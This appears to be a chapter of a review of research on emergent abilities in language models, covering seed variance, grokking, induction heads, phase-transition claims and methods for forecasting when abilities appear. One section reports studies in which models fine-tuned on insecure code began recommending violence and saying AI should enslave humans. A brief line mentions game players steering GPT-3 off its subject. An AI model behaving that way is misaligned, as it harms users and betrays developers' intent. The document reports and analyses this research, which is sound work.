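| Model size | Chance of a successful run | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| Second | 40% | 42% | 10% |
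| Third | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 74% | 90% |

The average score rises by 16 points at every step, but no run ever scores 42 or 58 per cent. A laboratory that trains one model at each size will see only scores of 10 or 90 per cent, so any change on its graph will be a rise or fall of 80 points.

The series has a 54 per cent chance of failing up to some size and succeeding from then on, which looks exactly like an emergent ability with a critical size. Two laboratories could easily find different critical sizes. There is a 39 per cent chance that at least one larger model does worse than a smaller one, and an 8 per cent chance that all four runs fail or all four succeed, giving a flat line. A continuous metric would not help, because the losses of failed and successful runs would also be far apart.

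Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a gradual change can lie behind a sudden one. In these experiments, though, the gradual change is in the probability that a training run produces a model with the ability. Each model either has the ability or lacks it, so a better metric for a single model can't reveal that change.

Some networks are too small for a task, as those who believe in critical sizes claimed. One-layer networks of any width never learned to count beyond their training length, although they counted almost perfectly within it. On the addition task, a cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once networks were just large enough. But most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so the size at which a single graph jumps can be much larger than the minimum size required.

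Chance may also explain some of the odder results in the literature. As Zhao and colleagues made the networks wider, average accuracy on the counting task first fell and then rose. The successful runs improved throughout, and the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve reliably with scale. On some of the remaining tasks larger models did worse, and on others the scores went up and down or showed no trend. One run at each size cannot show how many of these patterns would recur if the training were repeated.

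The same reasoning applies to studies that pool many models. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public test results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This is evidence against a critical size shared by all models, but much weaker evidence against jumps in individual models, because averaging over thousands of models would smooth those jumps out, as it does in the third column of the table.

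### Repeated runs of larger models

The main doubt about the work by Zhao and colleagues is whether it applies to the largest models. The networks that counted and added were small enough to train in a few hours on a single chip. The Qwen copies were bigger, but they shared nearly all their starting weights, and "success" for many of them meant little more than answering with a valid letter. Full training runs might vary more, because every weight would start at random, or less, because they would use far more text.

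Results seem to vary less in the few sets of runs repeated from scratch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across random seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden loss spikes during training.

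However, models with similar total scores can have different abilities. Runs with different seeds agreed on individual questions about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined the same models on single tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and found that some small models never learned them, while larger models learned them more often and earlier. The total score on a test of hundreds of small skills could look stable even if each skill were all or nothing.

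At a more realistic size, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. On every test, the final scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points or less, which is too small for two large, widely separated clusters. But all ten models were still at chance on standard MMLU, the test most likely to show a split, because training stopped too early. The model that did jump had 13 billion parameters and was trained only once, so we can't tell whether another seed would have jumped at the same point.

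Ten runs are also too few to rule out a rare outcome. If one run in twenty fails, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten will. At the frontier, where even a second full run would be very expensive, developers can't easily tell whether an ability is missing because the model is too small or because the run was unlucky. In the invented example, a laboratory that tested one model of the smallest size would have an 80 per cent chance of concluding that models of that size lack the ability. If it trained three, there would still be a 51 per cent chance that all three failed.

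## What changes inside a network when an ability appears?

If two copies of a network differ only in their random seed and only one learns to count, something inside them must differ. Researchers have looked for this difference by examining small networks before and after an ability appears. Their findings are relevant to the comparison with freezing water, whose molecules rearrange into a crystal.

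A jump in a score is evidence of an internal reorganisation if researchers can identify a structure that forms in the network at the same time, and if adding or removing that structure adds or removes the ability. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) also require several tasks to improve at once, because a useful structure should help with every task that depends on it. They call a measurement of the structure an "order parameter", a term from physics, where it can describe how regularly the molecules in ice are arranged.

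Most of this research is about jumps during training, when a network improves sharply between checkpoints. The 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities was about jumps between finished models of different sizes. Jumps during training can produce jumps between sizes. Suppose that in every thousand steps of training, a small model has a 0.1 per cent chance of acquiring a particular ability, a medium-sized one 0.5 per cent and a large one 2 per cent. After 143,000 steps, 13 per cent of small models will have the ability, 51 per cent of medium-sized ones and 94 per cent of large ones. Every model that acquires the ability does so suddenly, but there is no critical size, and the small models would catch up with enough training.

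### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network saw half the entries and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It had evidently memorised them, because it showed very little sign of being able to work out the other half until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on those entries then rose, and was close to perfect after nearly a million steps. The rise took up most of the training, although it looks sudden on a logarithmic axis.

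In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network got the remaining pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The trained network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. It then scores every possible answer c to the sum a + b with several waves of the form

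cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each wave peaks when c is the correct answer. When k is 1, the peak is so broad that the wave is still at 0.998 of its maximum at the next number up. The network instead uses five faster waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If weighted equally, they add up to 5 at the correct answer and about −2 at the next number up.

When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it. They also measured the loss throughout training, both with only the five frequencies left in and with only those five taken out. Both measures changed continuously before the accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The network first memorised the training examples, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped at the end, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking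 the weights, removed those memorised answers.

This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' view that a sudden result can hide gradual progress. However, a continuous metric alone would not have revealed the progress, because the ordinary loss on unseen sums also stayed high until late in training. Nanda and colleagues could measure it only because they had already worked out the algorithm.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes one explanation for why the general method replaces memorisation. With weights of the same total size, the general method produces a stronger output than memorisation does, so weight decay eventually favours it.

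Grokking need not involve a new circuit. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no circuits to reorganise. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on image and language tasks and eliminated it on arithmetic, so the delay between fitting the training data and generalising is not a fixed property of the task. Lubana and colleagues add that researchers generally study emergence in models that rarely see the same example twice. An explanation that starts with a network memorising its whole training set is unlikely to apply to those models.

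### Induction heads

The other well-known case comes from language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, and each head controls how much information a token receives from each earlier token. The weights a head gives to earlier tokens are its attention pattern.

Suppose a text contains the word "attention", split into the tokens "atten" and "tion", and "atten" later appears again. A model can use two attention heads in sequence to predict "tion". The first gives each token information about the one before it, so "tion" carries a record that it followed "atten". The second, called an induction head, finds the token with that record and raises the probability of "tion". This method works for any pair of tokens, including those in a name the model has never seen.

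*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links the formation of induction heads to a short window in training when models become much better at using earlier text. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and small models trained on a different dataset went through it in the same way. The models also got worse at predicting tokens that broke an earlier pattern, as would be expected from a new tendency to copy but not from general improvement.

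Induction heads may not cause an improvement just because they form at the same time. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on a copying task after a sudden drop in the loss, just as induction heads formed in their second layer. To check which heads were responsible, the researchers cut the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 points, so the first layer was not producing the answers by itself.

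Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training could change the network's parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these accounted for the formation of the induction head. Describing that process with three numbers instead of the full list of parameters comes close to meeting the strict definition of emergence. The time until the head appeared grew with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length made the time about four times as long.

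### Transplanting attention patterns

The best causal evidence from ordinary language models is in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani and colleagues. They used ten Pythia models at each of five sizes from *PolyPythias*, with checkpoints saved throughout training.

In the main task, the model was given a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. Other tasks included continuing a numbered list and identifying which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. The researchers counted an ability as present once the correct token became the model's most probable prediction.

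Every model with at least 160 million parameters eventually learned the copying task, but even models of the same size learned it at widely varying points in training. The probability of the correct token, a continuous metric, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps.

To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without the ability to the first one with it. They ran both models on the same text, but replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier model with the pattern from the later model. After testing every head this way, they picked the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the correct token and replaced all 16 patterns together. The earlier model then recovered most of the later model's performance.

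In the copying task, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. Afterward, one had learned to attend to the previous token and the other to the token that the model should copy. The earlier model evidently had the rest of the machinery already but lacked the right attention patterns. A safety test on that model would have found no ability, although changing 16 attention patterns was enough to produce it.

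Choosing the heads that help most on an example and then testing them on the same example makes the result look stronger than it is. But in the largest models, the lists of important heads for different copying examples overlapped nearly five times as much as random lists would, so the choice was not arbitrary. Different examples also became solvable at different times, so a score averaged over many examples would rise less abruptly than the probability for a single example. The models all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the result may not extend to abilities such as planning or advanced mathematics.

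### Why there is no half-learned pattern

To see why attention patterns appear suddenly, the same researchers trained transformers on a task where they knew the correct pattern. The input was a row of random bits. Each output bit was the parity of a few chosen input bits, meaning it was 1 if an odd number of them were 1 and 0 otherwise.

In a parity task, a network gains nothing by finding only some of the relevant bits. Suppose the answer depends on three bits and the network uses two of them, which are 1 and 0. If the third is 0, the answer is 1, and if the third is 1, the answer is 0. Two of the bits therefore predict the answer no better than none. Training usually works by making small improvements, but in this task none are available until the network is close to the right combination of bits.

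The number of possible combinations explains much of the difficulty:

| Bits in the input | Bits that determine each answer | Possible combinations | Result after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | almost no progress |
| 32 | 16 | 601 million | not learned |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | learned |

When the input had 16 bits and only three mattered, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply. Each drop came when the network learned the right bits for one position in the output. In one drop the researchers examined closely, two heads changed together from nearly uniform attention to the correct pattern. Networks with different random seeds learned the positions in different orders.

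When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct bits, the plateaus disappeared, and even the task with eight relevant bits out of 16 took fewer than 1,000 steps. In a second task, the relevant tokens were always close together, but the network took longer to find them in longer sequences. The same nudge cut the delay to about 100 steps, whatever the length.

The experiments also suggest that larger models acquire such abilities sooner mainly because they have more chances to find a useful pattern. Adding attention heads helped consistently, perhaps because each head can learn a useful pattern separately. Adding layers did not help consistently, and on the parity task, networks with eight or twelve layers failed where a single layer succeeded.

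Parity is an extreme case. Ordinary text contains many partial clues, so a model that attends to only some of the relevant words can often guess better than one that attends to none, which may be why many abilities improve gradually. The results also fit an earlier proposal that a model's overall loss falls smoothly because it combines the effects of many small skills, each learned abruptly at a different time.

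### The percolation model

Lubana and colleagues offer a formal model of such a change. They trained a small transformer on an invented language with 900 things, 18,000 properties and rules about which things could have which properties, such as that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The things and properties were divided equally into ten classes.

The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its success in matching verbs to subjects and objects rose from almost nothing to perfect, and the loss fell at the same time. It then got much better at unscrambling sentences and at building sentences from given words. It learned the rules about descriptive properties last, making little progress on them until roughly 10,000 steps and then improving steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. It eventually scored 30 to 35 per cent on these rules. Remembering pairs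 from training could have given it at most 20 per cent, so it must have been inferring pairs that it had never seen.

Percolation theory, which studies when scattered connections join up into one large network, suggests how. Draw a line between a thing and a property whenever the two occur together in the training text. If men walk, men are stoic and lawyers walk, a chain of lines connects lawyers to being stoic, even if no sentence has said so. While there are few lines, most chains are short. Once the number of lines passes a critical value, a single cluster begins to take in a sizeable share of the whole class. For E things and K properties, that value is about

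critical number of lines = √(E × K)

A class in the experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, which gives 162,000 possible pairs. The large cluster should start to form after about 400 pairs, or about 0.25 per cent of the total.

The model predicts that if the number of properties quadruples, the change will come after twice as much training. Results for the descriptive rules matched this prediction. But for unscrambling sentences about descriptive properties, the change came after about eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues could not explain this larger figure, which grew further when they doubled the number of things.

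In percolation, the large cluster starts from almost nothing and grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumping. This matches the gradual improvement on descriptive rules, but not the leap at 1,000 steps. The theory also describes connections in the training data. The experiments tested its prediction through the model's output and did not find the cluster inside the network.

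### A shift in generated text

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it with five seeds for 600 epochs (rounds of training) and analysed samples of its writing.

They called a word correct if it appeared in the training text, and counted the correct and incorrect words in every group of 21. They calculated the index of dispersion, the variance of these counts divided by their mean. It equals 1 if words occur at random, as in a Poisson distribution, and is lower if they are more evenly spread. They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the whole distribution of counts with the Poisson distribution.

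Both measures changed sharply between epochs 230 and 250, while the loss fell smoothly. In the same period, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked around epoch 250 and then dropped sharply, as words like "you" replaced fragments like "yo".

Hong and Hong regard the agreement between several measures as evidence of a real transition. But the measures are less independent than they seem. If each word is correct with independent probability p, the count in a group of 21 has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so

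index of dispersion for correct words = 1 − p

For incorrect words, the index equals p, the share of words that are correct. If that share rises from 10 to 80 per cent, the index falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect ones. This is essentially the reversal that Hong and Hong report, and it can happen without any reorganisation. The calculation doesn't explain why the change was concentrated in a few epochs, or why the index for correct words briefly went back towards 1. All the measures describe the text that the network produced, so it is unknown whether anything inside the network changed equally fast.

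### Emergent misalignment

Besides gaining abilities, a model can change how it behaves after a small amount of extra training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for programming help with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it harmless questions unrelated to programming. In about 20 per cent of its answers, it did things such as recommend violence or say that AI should enslave humans, which the original model never did. The figure was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

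The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means harmful or deceptive behaviour that the developers did not intend. Secure code did not cause it, and the same insecure code did not either when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. So the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

The effect supports the claim that small changes to an AI system can have large and distant consequences, but it need not be abrupt. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten training steps, with five random seeds. For about the first 40 steps, the probabilities of misaligned answers changed quickly whether the model was trained on secure or insecure code. After that, these log-probabilities rose steadily with insecure code and levelled off or fell with secure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026),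 in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that misalignment mostly grew logarithmically as the loss on the narrow training data fell, with some fluctuations.

In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in a model whose training could change only a very small set of added weights. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce it by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The direction in which the weights were moving turned sharply at about step 200, but the model's misalignment did not change with it. Later rounds showed no such turn, whether the model's behavior was improving or worsening.

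Rao and colleagues also seemed to find that 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign the model and keep it from becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Some of the sudden changes reported in this field may therefore come from details of the training data. Scoring may also contribute, since a common method counts an answer as misaligned only if another model rates it below 30 out of 100.

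It is also unclear whether a single internal change causes all the bad behaviour. Several studies that Betley and colleagues review found internal features, including one for a "toxic persona", that researchers could adjust to raise or lower misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a counterexample in a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the direction in its internal activity associated with its own misalignment made it behave better, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code made it behave worse. A method that suppresses misalignment from one source may therefore not work on misalignment from another.

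### How literal is "phase transition"?

A physicist would look for a change that gets sharper as the system gets larger, as well as a critical value and a structure that forms there. Testing for this sharpening, called finite-size scaling, helps to distinguish a phase transition from an ordinary steep curve. Hong and Hong leave this test to future work.

Simplified models come closest to showing a phase transition in the physical sense. Besides double descent in regression, Hong and Hong cite a theory of grokking by Rubin and colleagues. In this theory, memorising and generalising behave like competing phases in a two-layer network, which shifts from one to the other much as water turns to ice. Hong and Hong also cite a warning by Bahri and colleagues that real networks in training are far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor.

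Training time also doesn't correspond well to temperature. Water freezes at a particular temperature, but Pythia models of the same size acquired the copying ability at very different times. A closer comparison might be water below its freezing point, which can stay liquid until a crystal happens to form and then freezes quickly.

It is fair to call the change in the Pythia models a reorganisation, because researchers identified the attention patterns and produced the ability by transplanting them. But the change was much more local than freezing. It involved a limited number of heads, and a large model presumably forms a great many such circuits at different times. A whole range of abilities would appear together only if they all depended on one missing structure, as several tasks in the invented language depended on its grammar.

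## Can the arrival of an ability be forecast?

Forecasters can predict some abrupt changes, like the jam on the stadium ring, and miss some gradual ones. The sudden changes researchers have found inside small networks therefore don't settle whether developers will get any warning. The 2022 definition of an emergent ability combined sharpness with unpredictability, and according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took it as evidence against forecasting.

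Once scores on a task have begun to rise, researchers can fit a curve and extend it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, predicting its results on the HumanEval programming problems from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute. It did not publish the full method, and it said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Before scores rise, there is no trend to extend, so researchers have looked for other information in models that still seem unable to do the task.

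### Success rates close to zero

A small model that scores zero on a test may still answer a question correctly once in ten thousand attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates with a method called PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly, and a program checks each answer, until one or two are correct. If r correct answers take K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts, so the method could detect rates as low as about 0.001 per cent.

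To extrapolate, they combined the scaling law for loss with the rule that every token of the answer has to be right. If the loss on each token falls towards zero as a power of the number of parameters N, then

success rate = e^(−c/N^α)

where c and α are constants to fit. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted a curve to each question, and predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They did this for two series of models, one trained on code and the other on code and general text.

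| Test | Predicted score | Actual score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05 per cent figure that the paper highlights is the best of the four. The forecasts also covered only a short range, because the target model needed only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model used in the fit. The target model still failed at least 94 per cent of the time on every test, so the experiment didn't show whether the method could predict a steep rise.

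On five of eight tasks that involved unusual patterns, success grew faster with model size than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues fitted these curves afterwards but did not predict them. They suggest that a model may contain several circuits for the same task, each improving at its own rate, with the best one determining the result.

Suppose one circuit follows the formula with c = 8 and α = 0.1, another has c = 20 and α = 0.5, and N is in billions.

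| Parameters | Success rate of first circuit | Success rate of second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.03% | 0.0000002% |
| 10 billion | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| 100 billion | 0.6% | 14% |

Someone who had tested models with up to 10 billion parameters would have seen almost only the first circuit's slow improvement, and would predict a score of 0.6 per cent at 100 billion, when the actual score would be 14 per cent. More precise measurement would not help much, because the second circuit's contribution is far too small to detect until it nearly matches the first's. Hu and colleagues checked this explanation only by showing that a two-circuit curve fits the data better.

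Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead success rates can be predicted. They gave school maths problems to Pythia models of eight sizes and tried to predict the results of the model trained with the most compute from those of models trained with less. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. Even then, the forecast of the logarithm of the success rate was typically off by about 10 per cent, so for a true rate of 1 per cent the forecast might be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 per cent.

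At the recent growth rate of four to five times a year, compute increases a hundredfold in about three years. That much warning would be useful, but these models all had the same design and training data, and developers rarely leave either unchanged for that long.

### Multiple-choice scores

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect. Scores on these tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one, as Schaeffer and colleagues identified in 2024.

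For example, three models of increasing size might answer a question with four options. Each model's probabilities for the four options add up to less than 1 because the model also gives some probability to other text.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Each of the other two | Correct option's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% | right |
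| Medium | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 30% | wrong |
| Large | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 50% | right |

The probability of the correct option triples at each step, as regularly as in any scaling law. But the medium model gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option grew even more. A forecaster who knew only the first column of probabilities could not have predicted this error. The correct option's share also falls and then rises, even though it is a continuous measure.

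Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if it moves one of them above or below the correct option, so shifts in opposite directions need not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, so one could try to fit a separate trend to every wrong option on every question. The study left open whether such trends would be accurate enough, since the probabilities of wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

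### Forecasts from other tests

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families instead of training a series of their own. They collected the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so three summary numbers captured about 97 per cent of the variation in scores. The first, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80 per cent. These numbers coarse-grain the models' test scores rather than their internal workings.

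To predict a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the three numbers S₁, S₂ and S₃:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)))

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. Four of the tasks came from the 2022 catalogue, including unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. The forecasts were much more accurate than those based on training compute. With so many models, the supposed jumps looked like steep but smooth curves. The team published the formulas in May 2024 and found four months later that they also worked for 20 newer models.

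Fitting the curve requires some models that have begun to succeed. On the two arithmetic tasks, so many of the 47 weaker models were nearly perfect that the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value to make the test harder. They describe the remaining models as only slightly above chance, but the curve can be fitted to even a slight rise.

A larger drawback is that the inputs are themselves test scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that forecasters can't apply the method to a new model family until someone has trained and tested models from it. They therefore extrapolated general ability from release dates, then converted it into a score on a particular test. In a trial on past data from 38 models, the typical error for the best models was about 8 percentage points, compared with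 about 12 when the score was predicted directly from compute or release date.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compared the method of Ruan and colleagues with another way of summarising test scores. The other method had the lower error on 12 of 19 new tasks. If the two were equally good, it would do at least that well by chance about 18 per cent of the time. A scaling law that ignored test scores did worst, so forecasting from test scores seems sound, even if the best way to summarise them is uncertain.

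All such forecasts assume that future models will resemble past ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested predictions of newer models' abilities one semester ahead. A method based on comparing models in pairs underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, whose scores had risen sharply. It was more accurate for non-reasoning models of the same period.

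### Bringing the onset forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues used only models that did no better than chance to try to predict when an ability would appear. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear in even weaker ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw a similar shift when they trained older models on multiple-choice questions.

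Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and found the loss at which each version began to improve. They then fitted a curve to these thresholds:

threshold loss = k(log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of training examples, and k, α and C are constants. Extending the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning. The researchers checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU, school maths problems, common-sense questions and a grammar test.

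All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true threshold, the margin the researchers had set for success. That margin is fairly generous, since in another forecast in the same paper, a 0.15 fall in loss corresponded to more than a fourfold increase in parameters.

To see how early they could have made the forecasts, the researchers left out the later checkpoints. On MMLU and the maths problems, the method still worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear, but on the other two tests it needed models trained on about half. If frontier compute keeps growing at its recent rate, such forecasts would give between five months and a year of warning.

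The hardest task the researchers tried was APPS, a set of programming problems. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16 per cent on it. The researchers predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of about 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to test the prediction.

The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or merely reveals an ability that is already there. They also doubt that the method would work as well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. A laboratory worried about a dangerous ability would also have to collect examples of the dangerous task and train a model on them.

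### Warning signs inside the network

If one internal structure has to form before another, the first can be an early sign of the second. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction heads, which depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The models acquired the ability in almost the same order as they formed the earlier heads, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training before the ability appeared. If an ability took 90 days to appear, the same proportion would be about two weeks' warning.

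A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a signal gives useful warning.

Howe calibrated the forecast on 15 of the runs, then gave a 300-step range for each of the other 15. The ability appeared within the range every time. This is better than a guess based on the average, but the runs were similar enough that a prediction of step 6,525 for every run would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps.

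A warning system must also avoid false alarms. Howe trained ten models on text without repetition, where induction does not help, and five models with only one layer, which cannot learn induction. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which attending to the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction. With this language, the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction.

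The solution was to require both the internal signal and an early improvement in copying before the alarm went off. This combined alarm gave no false alarms in the trap language and went off a median of 1,900 steps before the ability appeared. Across all the experiments, it did not go off for any of the 33 models that could not acquire the ability, a result consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent.

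The length of the warning depended on the training settings. Halving the amount of text used at each step more than doubled it, as did halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. A proportional rule worked better, because the ability usually appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. Howe set a range around this figure before testing it on five new runs, and all five fell within it.

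Applying the method to frontier models would be much harder. Howe's networks were tiny, and researchers already knew which head to watch. Most abilities that worry policymakers have no known precursor. A frontier developer also usually has only one full training run and no comparable runs in which the ability is blocked, so it can't measure how often its alarm would be wrong.

### How often small experiments mislead

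Most forecasts of large models start with small ones, which can be misleading. Even the 39 per cent of tasks that improved regularly in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* might not do so in another experiment, because trends can depend on small details. In a test of conversational question answering, one collection of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured the models' loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies used similar training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

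Poor tuning is another source of error. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen training settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent for a 134-million-parameter model. A researcher who tries four settings at each size therefore has a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one good setting for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger. The small model will often look worse than it would with good tuning, which distorts the trend.

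Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make the best case that forecasts of test scores can work. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. On 12 popular tests, the formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the models used to fit it. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school maths problems, was 5.6. The usual approach, which predicts the loss first and then converts it into a score, was less accurate because the errors of the two steps compound.

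These results are compatible with the 39 per cent figure. Krajewski and colleagues used well-established tests, the same data mixture for every model in each fit, and a fixed ratio of training text to parameters. They left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. Their formula predicts how an ability will improve once it has appeared, not when it will appear.

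AI models cannot yet make these forecasts reliably either. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to forecast the course of training runs. Across all the data sources, none did better than simply repeating the last score. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of a run increased its error by 27 per cent. When scores were flat, the models tended to predict gains that did not occur, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to warn of new abilities.

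### Abilities nobody has thought to test

All these methods require someone to name the ability first. PassUntil needs a question with a checkable answer, the S-shaped curve needs weaker models' scores on the task, fine-tuning needs examples, and an internal alarm needs a known precursor. None of them would have led OpenAI to check whether players of a fantasy game could steer GPT-3 off the subject, as players of AI Dungeon later found they could.

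A model's general ability offers some guidance, since a model that does better on most tests will probably do better on tasks nobody has tried. But the point at which it can first do a particular task depends on the constants in that task's curve, and researchers can't fit those without scores on that task.

Howe also tried to build an alarm that did not require knowing what the network was about to learn. It monitored networks that memorise first and generalise later for general changes in their internal activity. In the first trials, it gave a median warning of 34,200 steps. But on new runs, it raised false alarms in networks that never learned to generalise. It was responding largely to changes Howe had made to the training rather than to the approaching ability.

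## Has progress at the frontier been sudden?

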